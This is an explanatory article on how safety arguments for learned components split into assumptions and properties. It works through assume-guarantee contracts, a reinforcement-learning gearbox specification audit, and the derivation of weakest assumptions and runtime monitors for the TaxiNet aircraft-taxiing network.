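# Assumptions and properties in the specification of learned components, and why data quality is hard to check in deployment

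## How a safety argument divides into assumptions and properties

Engineers justify putting a system into use with a safety case, a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that the system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts this common definition. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The safety case for a system that contains one is usually conditional: if certain assumptions hold and the learned component has certain properties, then the system is safe. An assumption is a statement the argument relies on about something outside the component. A property is something the component must guarantee whenever the assumptions hold.

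Suppose a carmaker fits a car with automatic braking for pedestrians. A classifier uses camera images to detect people in the road ahead, and hand-written control software applies the brakes when it detects one. The developers trained and tested the classifier on pictures of well-lit streets, and the safety case lists good lighting as an assumption. An owner then drives home at dusk, the classifier misses a pedestrian, and the car doesn't brake. Every step of the safety case may still be correct, because its conclusion covered only driving in good light. A system's operating conditions (or operational design domain) are the places, weather, users and equipment for which engineers declare it fit. Dusk was outside this car's operating conditions, but nothing in the car prevented the owner from driving then.

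### Requirements, domain assumptions and specifications

The split between assumptions and properties is older than its use in machine learning. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, two software researchers, worked it out in the 1990s for conventional programs. In their scheme a requirement R is what must be true in the world for the system to count as safe. Domain assumptions D describe how the world behaves regardless of the machine. A specification S prescribes what the machine does. The argument is complete when R follows from D and S together, which Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, write as

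D, S ⊨ R

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) explains that R has to concern the world because people judge a system by its effects there. Someone waiting for a lift wants the car to come to their floor and does not care what the controller's memory contains. Looking back on *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, her 1997 paper with Jackson, Zave goes further and says that requirements are only about the environment.

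The machine, though, can sense and affect the world only through an interface. A lift controller can switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor, but it has no direct access to the car's position. Facts about the equipment link the controller's actions to where the car stops. In Jackson's example, the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A controller that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on therefore leaves the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If a worn brake let the car coast for 12 inches, the same controller would still meet its specification but leave the car 3.75 inches above the floor.

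Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, turn this restriction into three tests. A requirement qualifies as a specification only if it refers to nothing beyond the interface, constrains only events that the machine controls, and depends only on the past. Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The requirement "Entries never exceed payments" fails because the machine receives no signal when a visitor enters and cannot make anyone insert a coin. But every entry begins with a push on the barrier, the machine can register both pushes and coins, and nobody can push a locked barrier. The developers can therefore replace the requirement with a rule that the barrier must be locked whenever the number of pushes so far equals the number of coins so far.

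The dusk classifier fits these tests badly. "Report a pedestrian whenever one is in the road" is not strictly a specification, because it refers to the pedestrian, and only the pixels are at the machine's interface. A strict specification would have to give the correct report for every possible image, and developers turn to training because nobody can write that down. Bennaceur and colleagues accordingly describe S as often underspecified in learned systems. The safety case lists the pedestrian rule as a property of the classifier, but the rule is a claim about the pixels and the street together, so whether it holds depends on the lens and the light as well as the software.

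### Combining components

Most systems have several parts, and one part often needs something that another has to supply. Researchers in software verification express this with a triple of an assumption A, a component M and a property P, which Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, give the exact meaning: for every environment E, if E and M running together satisfy A, then E and M running together satisfy P. Two such triples combine by a simple rule:

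1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: the first component guarantees P wherever A holds.
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: the second component guarantees A, with no assumption of its own.
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨P⟩: the two components running together guarantee P.

Line 2 discharges the assumption, which means it gives evidence that A holds instead of taking A for granted. With this rule, engineers don't have to examine every joint state of the two components, whose number soon grows too large for any computer's memory. The hard part is choosing A, because M₁ fails line 1 if A is too weak and M₂ fails line 2 if A is too strong. Cobleigh and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm that strengthens or weakens A after each counterexample, and tried it on software for an experimental NASA Mars rover.

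*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) applies the rule to a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. The braking system and the vehicle form M₁, and a neural network that reads the light from camera images forms M₂. M₁ guarantees that the car stops within three seconds whenever the *label* it receives is red. The statement that a red light always produces a red label is an assumption for the braking engineers and a property for the network's developers. So whether a statement is an assumption or a property depends on the component under study. An aircraft taxiing system that steers by a network's estimate of position divides in the same way. Jackson makes the same observation about ordinary software, noting that to the developers of an operating system's kernel, the other programs on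 the same computer belong to the environment.

Assumptions cannot be passed from part to part indefinitely. If the network's guarantee depends on good light, no other component supplies that light, so no proof about the software can discharge the assumption.

### When the assumption is false

Engineers often combine an assumption A and a guarantee G into a contract. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, in which a valid implementation satisfies "A implies G" and a valid environment satisfies A. Each of these needs its own evidence. In logic, "A implies G" is false only when A is true and G is false, which gives the following results for a drive on which the car meets a pedestrian.

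| Good light (A) | Pedestrian detected (G) | "A implies G" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | Car brakes |
| Yes | No | False | Car does not brake |
| No | Yes | True | Car brakes |
| No | No | True | Car does not brake |

In the last row, the drive at dusk, the classifier misses the pedestrian but still satisfies its contract because the contract's assumptions do not hold. It would satisfy the contract at dusk even if it returned random answers. Logicians call this kind of truth vacuous, and contract theory allows it deliberately. *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) defines a contract so that the guarantees hold "ipso facto" when the assumptions fail. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) rewrites every guarantee as "G, or not A", which does not change which components satisfy the contract. The convention is reasonable,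 since a supplier can hardly answer for conditions outside the agreement. But it also means that a system can be unsafe even when a proof about its component is correct.

Accidents of this kind happened before anyone put neural networks in vehicles. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, overran the runway and crossed an earth bank; two people died, as Ladkin recounts. *Requirements and Risks*, Kang's lecture on machine learning in production, simplifies the case. The requirement was that reverse thrust, which slows the aircraft, be available if and only if the aircraft is on the ground. The software enabled it if and only if the wheels were turning, on the assumption that wheels turn exactly when an aircraft is on the ground. In this version, the wheels did not turn on the wet runway, and the software overrode the pilot while still meeting its specification.

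Vacuous satisfaction also distorts test statistics. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for verifying systems with learned components, defines the probability of satisfying a contract as the probability that a run of the system satisfies "A implies G". In an invented example, the classifier misses 0.1% of pedestrians in good light and 10% at dusk, with one pedestrian per drive and 5% of drives at dusk. The classifier then satisfies its contract on 99.9% of drives but misses the pedestrian on about 0.6%, roughly six times the 0.1% that the contract figure suggests. If half of all drives are at dusk, the contract figure improves slightly, to 99.95%, but the miss rate rises to about 5%.

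Narrowing the assumption has a similar effect. *Composition and Merging* defines refinement so that the stricter of two contracts guarantees at least as much and assumes no more. Developers whose classifier fails its tests can therefore make it meet the contract by adding assumptions, such as no dark coats or no small children, without changing the classifier. Each added assumption moves some real street scenes into the lower half of the table. Anyone judging a safety case has reason to ask when and why each assumption was added.

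Vin and colleagues address the gap with a second contract for the conditions that the first leaves out. Their example car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with a radar, a laser and a learned camera system, and uses the median of the three readings. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are within the permitted error, so the median is too, regardless of the camera's reading. A proof covers this case, so the simulated tests can focus on the remaining conditions, in which the car depends on sensors whose accuracy isn't guaranteed.

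### Training data and operating data

The only data a hand-written controller depends on are the readings it receives in operation. A learned component also depends on its training data, which largely determine the function it computes from images to reports. Its operating data then determine which parts of that function the system uses. The safety case therefore needs data-quality assumptions, namely that both the training data and the operating data are accurate, representative, correctly labelled and free of tampering.

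Training data enter even a formal proof. In the traffic-light study, Păsăreanu and colleagues group training inputs that lie close together and share a label. They then use a solver to check that the network gives that same label to every possible input x within a radius r of the group's centre c:

if |x − c| < r, then Label(x) = Label(c)

On networks that give collision-avoidance advice to drones, they proved 177 such regions safe, 125 of them against every wrong answer and 52 against particular wrong answers. These results are strong because each covers every input in a region, not just a sample. But they depend on the original labels being correct. If someone had labelled a cluster of red lights as green, the same solver could prove that the network always classifies them as green. The contract also guarantees nothing about inputs outside the regions, which may include an image taken at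 dusk.

Operating data can drift away from training data even when the training data had no faults. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a camera may take more pictures at dusk, but the correct label for a person in a dark coat is still "person". Concept shift is a change in the right answer for the same input. Kang gives the example of customers' tastes changing, so that a product recommendation that was once good becomes a bad one.

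Bennaceur and colleagues searched for failures of this sort in a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians, varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing. The car failed to brake properly in some scenarios with children, with people crossing from left to right, and with bad weather. They ask whether each failure occurred within the intended operating conditions. A failure within those conditions is a real fault, while a failure in extreme fog shows that the conditions were not defined carefully enough. The developers can then change the specification, for instance by retraining on new pictures, revise the requirement, or restate the domain assumptions. For the dusk classifier, restating the assumptions is easiest, since it only requires adding the words "daylight only" to the safety case. That makes the argument D, S ⊨ R valid again, but it protects pedestrians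 only if the car also has a monitor, a check that raises an alarm in operation when an assumption or property appears to fail, and a fallback, such as handing control to the driver.

A light sensor can detect dusk, so that assumption is fairly easy to monitor. Data quality is much harder. Someone has to check whether an image shows what is really in the road, or whether a label is right, by comparing it with the ground truth, which is the actual state of the world that a reading, label or prediction should match. During development, people can supply the ground truth by marking the pedestrians in the pictures. In operation nobody does this, and the carmaker installed the classifier because the car had no other way to tell whether a person was in the road. A car with an instrument that reliably detected every pedestrian could check the classifier's data as they arrived, but it would not need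 the classifier.

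## Writing the specification: a gearbox controller worked through

Before a system goes into use, the people who write its specification have to separate the assumptions that a cheap instrument can check from those that no existing instrument can. In *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA memorandum, van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) list the assumptions and requirements for an automatic gearbox whose software learns when to change gear. They call it a toy example, and it is short enough to check line by line.

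### The controller and its requirements

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a reward or a penalty, and revises its estimate of that action's value. The gearbox controller receives its state as three numbers: the car's speed, the engine speed in units of 500 revolutions per minute (RPM), and the current gear. It can shift up, shift down or stay in gear. It learns by basic Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. The controller usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random, in case another action is better.

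The controller receives its largest reward when the car reaches 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and this reward is smaller the longer the car takes. Small rewards for speed guide it along the way. It receives a large penalty if the car has not reached that speed after 40 seconds, and another for any action that would break the gearbox, such as shifting down at high engine speed.

Van Wesel and Goodloe set eight safety requirements:

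- **R1 and R2:** the controller does not shift down in first gear or up in fifth.
- **R3 and R4:** it does not cause the engine to exceed 6,000 RPM, or to fall below 1,000 RPM in any gear but first.
- **R5:** it does not shift twice immediately in a row.
- **R6:** it does not shift too quickly.
- **R7 and R8:** its learning converges, meaning that its estimates settle down, and the rate of convergence has a bound.

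### Four kinds of assumption

The memorandum sorts assumptions into four kinds. Environment assumptions are about the physical surroundings, such as the slope of the road. Platform assumptions are about the other parts of the system, including how accurate they are and whether they break. Data assumptions are about the examples or feedback from which the component learns. Algorithm assumptions are about the learning method, such as the assumption that the chosen rewards lead to good behaviour.

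A table in the memorandum shows how these kinds of assumption depend on each other. Platform assumptions can rest on the environment, data assumptions on both, and algorithm assumptions on all three, so one false assumption can make several others false. For example, if the engine-speed sensor is accurate only above freezing, an environment assumption fails on a freezing night and the sensor becomes inaccurate. A controller that is still learning then learns from the wrong readings, so its data no longer describe the car. Its estimates may settle on shift points that suit the faulty readings, or never settle. The effects can continue after the weather warms, because noise in training data can affect all of a learned component's later output, as van Wesel and Goodloe point out.

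They illustrate a dependency with a sensor whose accuracy holds only within a temperature range, but the gearbox list contains no assumption about temperature.

### Auditing the list

The table below gives a possible check for each assumption. The instruments for AE1 and AE2 and the two checks for AA1 come from the memorandum. The rest, including who would do the work, follows ordinary engineering practice.

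| Assumption | What would check it | Who and when |
|---|---|---|
| AE1: no slope steeper than 20% | Accelerometer, with the speed sensor | Vehicle engineers, during driving |
| AE2: the car moves forward | Speed sensor | Vehicle engineers, during driving |
| AP1: engine and gearbox work as expected | Bench tests and servicing, once "as expected" has a definition | Manufacturer before sale, garages afterwards |
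| AP2: the engine can handle 1,000 to 6,000 RPM | Endurance test | Engine maker, before sale |
| AP3: sensor readings are accurate to ±5% | Comparison with a reference instrument | Supplier before sale, garages at each service |
| AP4: sensors do not fail | Failure records, comparison with a spare sensor | Supplier before sale, on-board software during driving |
| AA1: the algorithm converges | Mathematical proof; trend in rewards as a rough guide | Developers, before and during use |
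| AD1: similar inputs have similar outputs (proximity) | Spot checks on recorded data | Developers, before release |
| AD2: outputs change smoothly between known points | Spot checks on recorded data | Developers, before release |
| AD3: no adversary interferes | Nothing in the data alone; access controls give indirect evidence | Security engineers, before and during use |

Slope is one of the easy things to check, but even this check depends on other items on the list. At a steady speed on a 20% slope, gravity adds about 1.9 m/s² to an accelerometer's reading. A car on a flat road that reaches 30 metres per second in 16 seconds produces nearly the same reading. Telling the two apart requires the speed sensor, so the check on AE1 relies on AP3 and AP4, and a broken speed sensor could hide a steep hill.

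Engine speed is a better example of a useful assumption because AP3 gives a number that engineers can work with. If a reading can be 5% too low, a reading of 5,700 RPM may mean a true speed of 6,000. If it can be 5% too high, a reading of 1,050 may mean 1,000. To satisfy R3 and R4, the controller has to keep its readings between 1,050 and 5,700. Engineers can also use the number to find a design fault. If the state holds only whole units of 500 RPM, as a table of estimates requires, the controller cannot distinguish a reading of 5,600 from one of 5,740, although only the higher one could mean an engine above the limit.

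An instrument can measure slope and engine speed at a given moment, but proximity is a claim about every pair of similar inputs, and smoothness is a claim about the gaps between measurements, where there is no data. Van Wesel and Goodloe define a smooth function as one with derivatives of all orders everywhere. Under this definition, the controller cannot be smooth, because at some engine speed the right action jumps from "stay" to "shift up". Proximity fails there too, because two nearly equal readings on either side of that point need different actions. Perhaps the two assumptions concern the physics of the car instead, but the list does not make this clear. Basic Q-learning keeps a separate estimate for each state, so it does not obviously need either assumption. A reviewer cannot tell which requirement would fail if AD1 or AD2 were false.

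AD3 has a clear meaning, but the car cannot test it directly. A range check would catch an attacker who reports a speed of 900 metres per second, but not one who lowers every engine-speed reading by a tenth. Those readings would all look ordinary, yet the engine would be running at 6,300 RPM when the reading was 5,670. The car could compare engine speed with road speed, since the gear ratio relates the two, but this fails if the attacker alters both consistently.

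Van Wesel and Goodloe conclude that checking data assumptions may be feasible only before deployment, when developers have the whole data set. Even then, they expect it to be hard to establish statistically that proximity holds and that samples are independent and identically distributed.

### Weaknesses in the list

R7 requires convergence and AA1 assumes it, so an argument that uses AA1 to support R7 is circular. Van Wesel and Goodloe explain that they added the assumption because the general proof of convergence for Q-learning may not hold in practice. Listing the conditions of the proof would be more informative. Two of them are that the learner keeps trying every action in every state and that the car keeps responding in the same way. Engineers can check whether a worn clutch has changed the car's response, but the assumption that the algorithm converges gives them nothing to inspect.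 Convergence is also a weak guarantee, since a controller can settle on bad behaviour.

The first condition conflicts with R1, because a learner that tries every action will sometimes shift down in first gear. The memorandum's solution is a small checking program that intercepts each command and makes the controller choose again if the action is illegal. R1 and R2 then depend only on the checking program and a correct gear reading, not on what the controller has learned. The drawback is that the checking program and the controller become tightly coupled.

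AP4, the assumption that sensors never fail, is false of any real sensor. It is worded "from a software perspective", which leaves sensor failures to the hardware engineers. Van Wesel and Goodloe admit that backup sensors cost money and take up space, and that fault tolerance is never perfect. If the engine-speed sensor sticks at 3,000 RPM, the controller receives a normal reading, and so does any monitor that uses the same sensor. A realistic version of AP4 would state a failure rate and specify what the car does after a failure.

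The most serious gap concerns R3 and R4. The checking program has to predict whether an action will push the engine past its limit. Van Wesel and Goodloe suggest learning a model of the car during training and using it to verify a weaker requirement, for example that the probability of exceeding 6,000 RPM is at most 10⁻⁵. They acknowledge that this relies heavily on the training environment being representative of the place of use. This data-quality assumption is missing from AD1 to AD3. The probability also lacks a unit. If it applies to each gear change, a car that changes gear 200 times a day could exceed the limit about once every 500 days.

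Van Wesel and Goodloe make "too quickly" in R6 precise by requiring at least η "stay" actions between any two shifts. Any η of one or more rules out two shifts in a row, so R5 is redundant. The controller's state contains no record of its last shift, so the controller cannot learn to follow R6 reliably, and the checking program has to enforce it. R6 can also conflict with R3, because under hard acceleration the engine may near 6,000 RPM again before η steps have passed. The specification sets no priority between the two requirements.

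### A procedure

The audit suggests an order of work for other systems:

1. State the requirement as a fact about the world, with numbers and units.
2. List every fact outside the learned component that the argument for this requirement uses.
3. For each fact, name an owner, a check, a time for the check, and the consequence if the fact is false.
4. Remove any assumption that restates a requirement, and any that no requirement uses.
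5. Search for facts that the argument uses but the list leaves out.

For R3, one such fact is the accuracy of the engine-speed sensor. The supplier is responsible for it, and a garage can check it at each service. If the error grows from 5% to 8%, the engine may be running at about 6,200 RPM when the sensor reads 5,700, which would damage the engine unless the controller shifts earlier or the car limits its power.

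Finding an owner can be difficult when different teams build the component and the system. To help them divide the work, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) separate qualities that developers can test on the component from those they can test only on the whole system in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*. Of 80 groups of qualities drawn from standards and earlier studies, they judged 44 testable on the component and 10 testable only on the system. They also asked 22 practitioners what they test or ought to test. Accuracy and similar measures were the most common answers, and most other qualities came up only once or twice. A developer who tests only the gearbox's learned shift points would never examine AP3 or AP4.

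Owners also have to talk to each other. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) requires a detector to recognise a stop sign in 95% of video frames once the car is within 80 metres. That distance depends on assumptions about the car's top speed and worst braking performance. If the vehicle team later raises the top speed without telling the detector's developers, the detector can pass all its tests and still report the sign too late.

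### What AMLAS asks developers to record

In the AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to uncover implicit assumptions when they translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the learned component. Developers must then add each assumption to the description of the operating environment or turn it into a safety requirement. When they write requirements for the training data, they must record the assumptions they make about that environment and justify in a separate report why the data requirements are sufficient.

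A data generation log records the decisions made in collecting, processing and adding data. For example, if a team films roads from an experimental version of a vehicle, it should record in the log the assumption that the differences between that version and the one that will be deployed do not affect the video. During operation, the system must monitor whether its key assumptions hold and limit the risk if one fails.

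AMLAS mainly covers components that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, but the gearbox controller learns from experience it generates by driving. For components that learn this way, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, replace the data sets with three plans: one for training, one for the developers' tests, and one for verification by an independent team. They also require the development log to include the reward function. A reviewer of the gearbox could then see that the rewards described in the memorandum include no penalty for shifting too quickly.

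These records preserve assumptions that somebody has noticed. Even the AMLAS argument template includes an explicit assumption that the wider safety process has identified the right requirements for the component. Hawkins and colleagues leave the evidence for this assumption to the safety case for the whole system.

### Searching for unstated assumptions

One way to search is to read the requirements closely. Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, define the hidden assumptions of a requirement R as

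A(R) = W(R) \ E(R)

where W(R) is everything a competent software architect would have to take as true to implement R correctly, and E(R) is the part that R states. Their tool uses language models to find suspect phrases and propose the missing facts, which an analyst then confirms or edits. "Quickly", the weak word in R6, is the first example in their list of vague terms. In a human evaluation, 81% of the tool's findings were correct, and it found 78% of the assumptions that annotators had marked. The second figure cannot count assumptions that the annotators missed too. The test also used general software requirements, so it says little about learned components.

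Harel, Aßmann and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems*, generate questions from the structure of a design. A state diagram treats each change of state as instantaneous, so they ask what could happen partway through. In a real gearbox, changing gear takes time and the engine may speed up meanwhile, so a command given at a reading of 5,700 RPM could come too late.

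Harel and colleagues tried automating such reviews with GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed. When they asked it for the assumptions behind the equations of a pendulum, it listed thirteen but left out that the pivot is fixed and that the motion stays in one plane. It got both right when they asked about them directly, which suggests that a standing list of questions is useful even to a reviewer who knows the answers. The trials were informal, and Harel and colleagues report no success rate.

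Knowledge of causes can reveal what is missing from the data. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes work with Siemens engineers on a detector of cooling faults in electric motors. The team drew a causal diagram, looked for common causes that could create misleading correlations, and checked that sensors could observe them. A broken fan blade makes the motor vibrate and can also reduce cooling, so a detector trained only on such cases might treat any vibration as a cooling fault. The team therefore required training examples in which a mechanical fault causes vibration but no cooling fault. They also required an extra sensor for the surrounding temperature.

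Engineers can also derive testable predictions from the diagram, such as that vibration should not vary with the surrounding temperature. Doing the same exercise for the gearbox would show that slope affects how the car responds to a shift but is missing from the controller's state. Heyn and colleagues present their work as a vision based on three workshops and have not measured whether it improves a detector.

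Engineers can also search for failures and ask which assumption each one breaks. Bennaceur and colleagues do this in REAL, the framework behind their simulated braking car. In the runs that tested pedestrian size, the original car hit every child. Further training on 1,000 images of children ended these collisions in normal weather. A separate change made the car brake gently when it was only 30% confident of a pedestrian. This cut child collisions to 2 in 25 runs (8%), though with so few runs the true rate could be as high as about 26%.

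These gains come from standard repairs, and Bennaceur and colleagues do not attribute them to the framework alone. They did not compare REAL with another method or involve real stakeholders. They also do not claim to find every failure, because the search varies only the factors that somebody has written into it. For the gearbox, the search would not simulate driving in the cold unless somebody had listed temperature as a factor.

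Harder tests can expose an assumption about where the system starts. Imrie and colleagues trained a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal on at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones on any mission. In 500 trials with random starting positions, it reached the goal 60.8% of the time and averaged 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. In 250 trials that began close to an obstacle, the figures were 57.6% and 23.5 steps. The drop in successful missions could be chance, but the average time in unsafe zones was well over the limit. Even the 15.5-step average does not show that every mission met the limit. A gearbox team could do the same by starting its tests at 5,700 RPM on a 20% slope.

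## Deriving what the learned component must guarantee

People wrote the gearbox specification by listing requirements and assumptions by hand. For some systems, engineers can instead calculate what the learned component must guarantee. They start from the system requirement and a model of the hand-written parts, then work backwards to the outputs that keep the system safe. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along an airport taxiway.

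TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between its heading and that line in degrees. A controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. For safety, the project's industrial partner required the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centre line and its heading to stay within 35 degrees of the line.

As in the traffic-light example, M₁ contains the parts that engineers can model, which here are the controller and the aircraft's movement. M₂ contains the camera and the network. The coarsest version of the model has three positions and three headings. The aircraft is at the centre if it is within 2.7 metres of the line, and otherwise on the left or right. Its heading is straight if it is within about 11.7 degrees of the line, and otherwise left or right. The aircraft starts at the centre, heading straight,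 and shifts by at most one position per step.

Păsăreanu and colleagues first checked M₁ with perfect estimates and found no violations. Any violation in the model therefore comes from a wrong estimate.

### The weakest assumption

If the engineers assumed perfect estimates, the aircraft would be safe on paper, but no network could meet the assumption. They want the least demanding condition that still guarantees safety, which researchers call the weakest assumption. For a component M and a property P, it is the assumption A such that, for every other component N,

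M ‖ N ⊨ P if and only if N ⊨ A

The "if" makes A strong enough to guarantee safety, and the "only if" ensures that A never excludes a safe component. Here M is the controller and the aircraft, P is the pair of safety limits, and N is any camera and network. The assumption describes whole sequences of estimates because the effect of one estimate depends on where earlier ones have taken the aircraft.

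The algorithm treats every part as a state machine and has five steps:

1. **Compose.** Combine M₁ with an error model, which enters an error state as soon as the aircraft breaks a limit. Let the estimates take any value, however wrong. Hide every event outside the chosen interface.
2. **Propagate errors backwards.** If a state can lead to an error through an event that the network cannot prevent, such as the aircraft's own movement, mark that state as an error too. Afterwards, only an estimate can lead into the error state.
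3. **Determinise.** If the same visible events could lead to several states, merge those states into one. If any of them is an error, the merged state is an error.
4. **Complete.** Some events can never occur in some states. Direct them to an extra state in which everything is allowed, so that the assumption does not restrict events that cannot happen.
5. **Remove the error state**, along with every transition into it. The sequences that remain are the safe ones.

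Step 2 matters because an unsafe estimate leads to an error later. Suppose the aircraft is on the right side of the taxiway, heading right, and the controller has already chosen to go straight. The aircraft will leave the taxiway on its next movement, and no later estimate can prevent this. The algorithm therefore moves the error back to the estimate that caused the command.

### A local specification worked through

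Developers often test a network on single images, and an assumption about sequences is awkward to apply to them. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore extract local specifications from the error states. Each specification lists the acceptable estimates for one true state of the aircraft.

Take an aircraft on the right of the taxiway, heading right. If it goes straight, it leaves the taxiway. If it turns further right, its heading passes 35 degrees. The only safe command is a left turn, and the controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates. Writing each state as (position, heading), the local specification is:

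true state = (right, right) ⇒ estimate is (right, right), (right, straight) or (centre, right)

Two of these three estimates are wrong but harmless. Suppose the aircraft is 6 metres to the right with a heading of 20 degrees. The controller still turns left if the network gets only one of these wrong, reporting either a heading of 0 degrees or a position of 1 metre. If the network makes both mistakes, the estimate is (centre, straight), so the controller goes straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

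The same reasoning applies to all seven states the aircraft can reach in the model. Păsăreanu and colleagues also list how often TaxiNet confuses each position and each heading, and they treat the two kinds of error as independent. The last two columns below combine those rates under the same assumption.

| True position, heading | Safe commands | Estimate exactly right | Estimate safe |
|---|---|---|---|
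| Centre, straight | Any | 65% | 100% |
| Centre, left | Straight or right | 92% | 99.8% |
| Centre, right | Straight or left | 50% | 90% |
| Left, straight | Straight or right | 22% | 99% |
| Left, left | Right only | 31% | 97% |
| Right, straight | Straight or left | 41% | 88% |
| Right, right | Left only | 31% | 74% |

TaxiNet is equally accurate in the two states with only one safe command, but its estimates lead to that command 97% of the time on the left and only 74% on the right. On the left, its usual error is to estimate the position as the centre, which does not change the command. On the right, it also often gets the heading wrong. A requirement that set only a minimum accuracy would not distinguish between the two states.

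*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found a similar pattern in simulations of a TaxiNet controller. It compared an aircraft steered using camera images with one steered using its true position. The extra violations caused by using the camera were mostly near the edges of the runway and were not symmetrical between left and right.

A network that satisfies every local specification also satisfies the weakest assumption, but the reverse is not true. Suppose a fault makes the network report (centre, straight) for every image. The model aircraft starts at the centre, never turns and stays safe, so the faulty network satisfies the weakest assumption. But it breaks the local specification for (right, right), a state that this aircraft never reaches. The stricter local specifications are more useful for testing single images because they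 would expose the fault.

Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using local specifications in training too, so that the network has more freedom where errors are harmless. They did not test whether this produces a better network. Their industrial partner was using the specifications to help work out requirements for the network.

The calculation runs quickly on a laptop. With three positions, the assumption has 7 states, M₁ has 99, and the algorithm takes less than a tenth of a second. With 101 positions, the assumption has 301 states, M₁ has 92,709, and the algorithm takes about 82 seconds. The network's size does not affect the running time, because the algorithm does not analyze the network.

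### Why a monitor without the true position must be stricter

The weakest assumption can also serve as a monitor that stops the aircraft when the next estimate would be unsafe. But checking the full assumption requires the aircraft's true position, which the system doesn't have. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore run the algorithm again with only the estimates visible.

Hiding events provably never makes the assumption more permissive. If a monitor cannot distinguish two true states, it has to reject any estimate that would be unsafe in either. Suppose the aircraft is heading straight but may have started at the centre or on the left, and the network reports (right, straight). The controller will turn left, which is safe if the aircraft started at the centre but takes it off the taxiway if it started on the left. A monitor that observes the true position can allow the estimate at the centre,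 but one that observes only estimates must reject it in both cases.

Sometimes no estimate is acceptable. If the aircraft may be either on the left heading left or on the right heading right, it must turn right in the first case and left in the second. The monitor then has to stop the aircraft immediately.

In the published TaxiNet model, though, the monitor can work out the hidden true position from the commands, because the aircraft starts at a known point and each command has exactly one result. The assumption therefore has 7 states, one for each state the aircraft can reach. For the same reason, the model aircraft could taxi safely without its camera.

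A real aircraft needs the camera because wind, tyres and slopes make its movement less predictable. If a gust pushes it one position to the right, the monitor's record of its position becomes wrong, and the proof no longer applies. With the monitor, the proof doesn't depend on the network being accurate, but it does depend on an accurate model of the aircraft's movement. It also depends on stopping being safe, which may not be true on a busy taxiway.

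### How often the monitor would stop the aircraft

To find out how restrictive the monitor is, Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 images from the industrial partner and counted how often each true state led to each estimate. They put these frequencies into a model in place of the camera and network. Using PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in such models, they confirmed that the monitored aircraft never broke either limit.

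PRISM then calculated the probability that the network would violate the assumption within a given number of steps. For both versions of the network tested, this probability approached 1 as the number of steps grew, but it rose much more slowly for the more accurate version. The probability approaches 1 because the risk recurs at every step. If the chance of a violation were 1% at each step, the chance of at least one violation would reach 63% after 100 steps and 99% after about 460.

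Under the error rates behind the table, an aircraft at the centre and heading straight has a 29% chance of turning right unnecessarily. If it does, the next estimate has a 26% chance of being unsafe. Counting left turns too, the monitor would stop the aircraft within two steps about 8% of the time. The monitored system is safe in the model, but with this network it would stop aircraft too often to be practical at an airport.

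### The part that nobody can prove

The algorithm supplies only the M₁ half of the assume-guarantee rule. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that proving M₂ satisfies the assumption is infeasible, partly because the network is so complex. Even with a small network, a proof would need a precise mathematical description of every image the camera might take, including the effects of changing light, weather and lens imperfections. Păsăreanu describes the task as "difficult (impossible?)" in her slides for a 2023 talk, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*.

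Engineers can measure the network's behaviour instead. The frequencies in the PRISM model come from a method that Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) describe in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They tabulate the true states of the test images against the network's estimates in a confusion matrix C, then divide each count by the total for its row:

probability of estimate e in true state s = C(s, e) / (sum of row s)

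For example, the aircraft was heading straight in 7,035 of the images, and the network estimated the heading correctly in 4,748 of them. The model therefore uses 67.5% as the probability of a correct estimate when the aircraft is heading straight.

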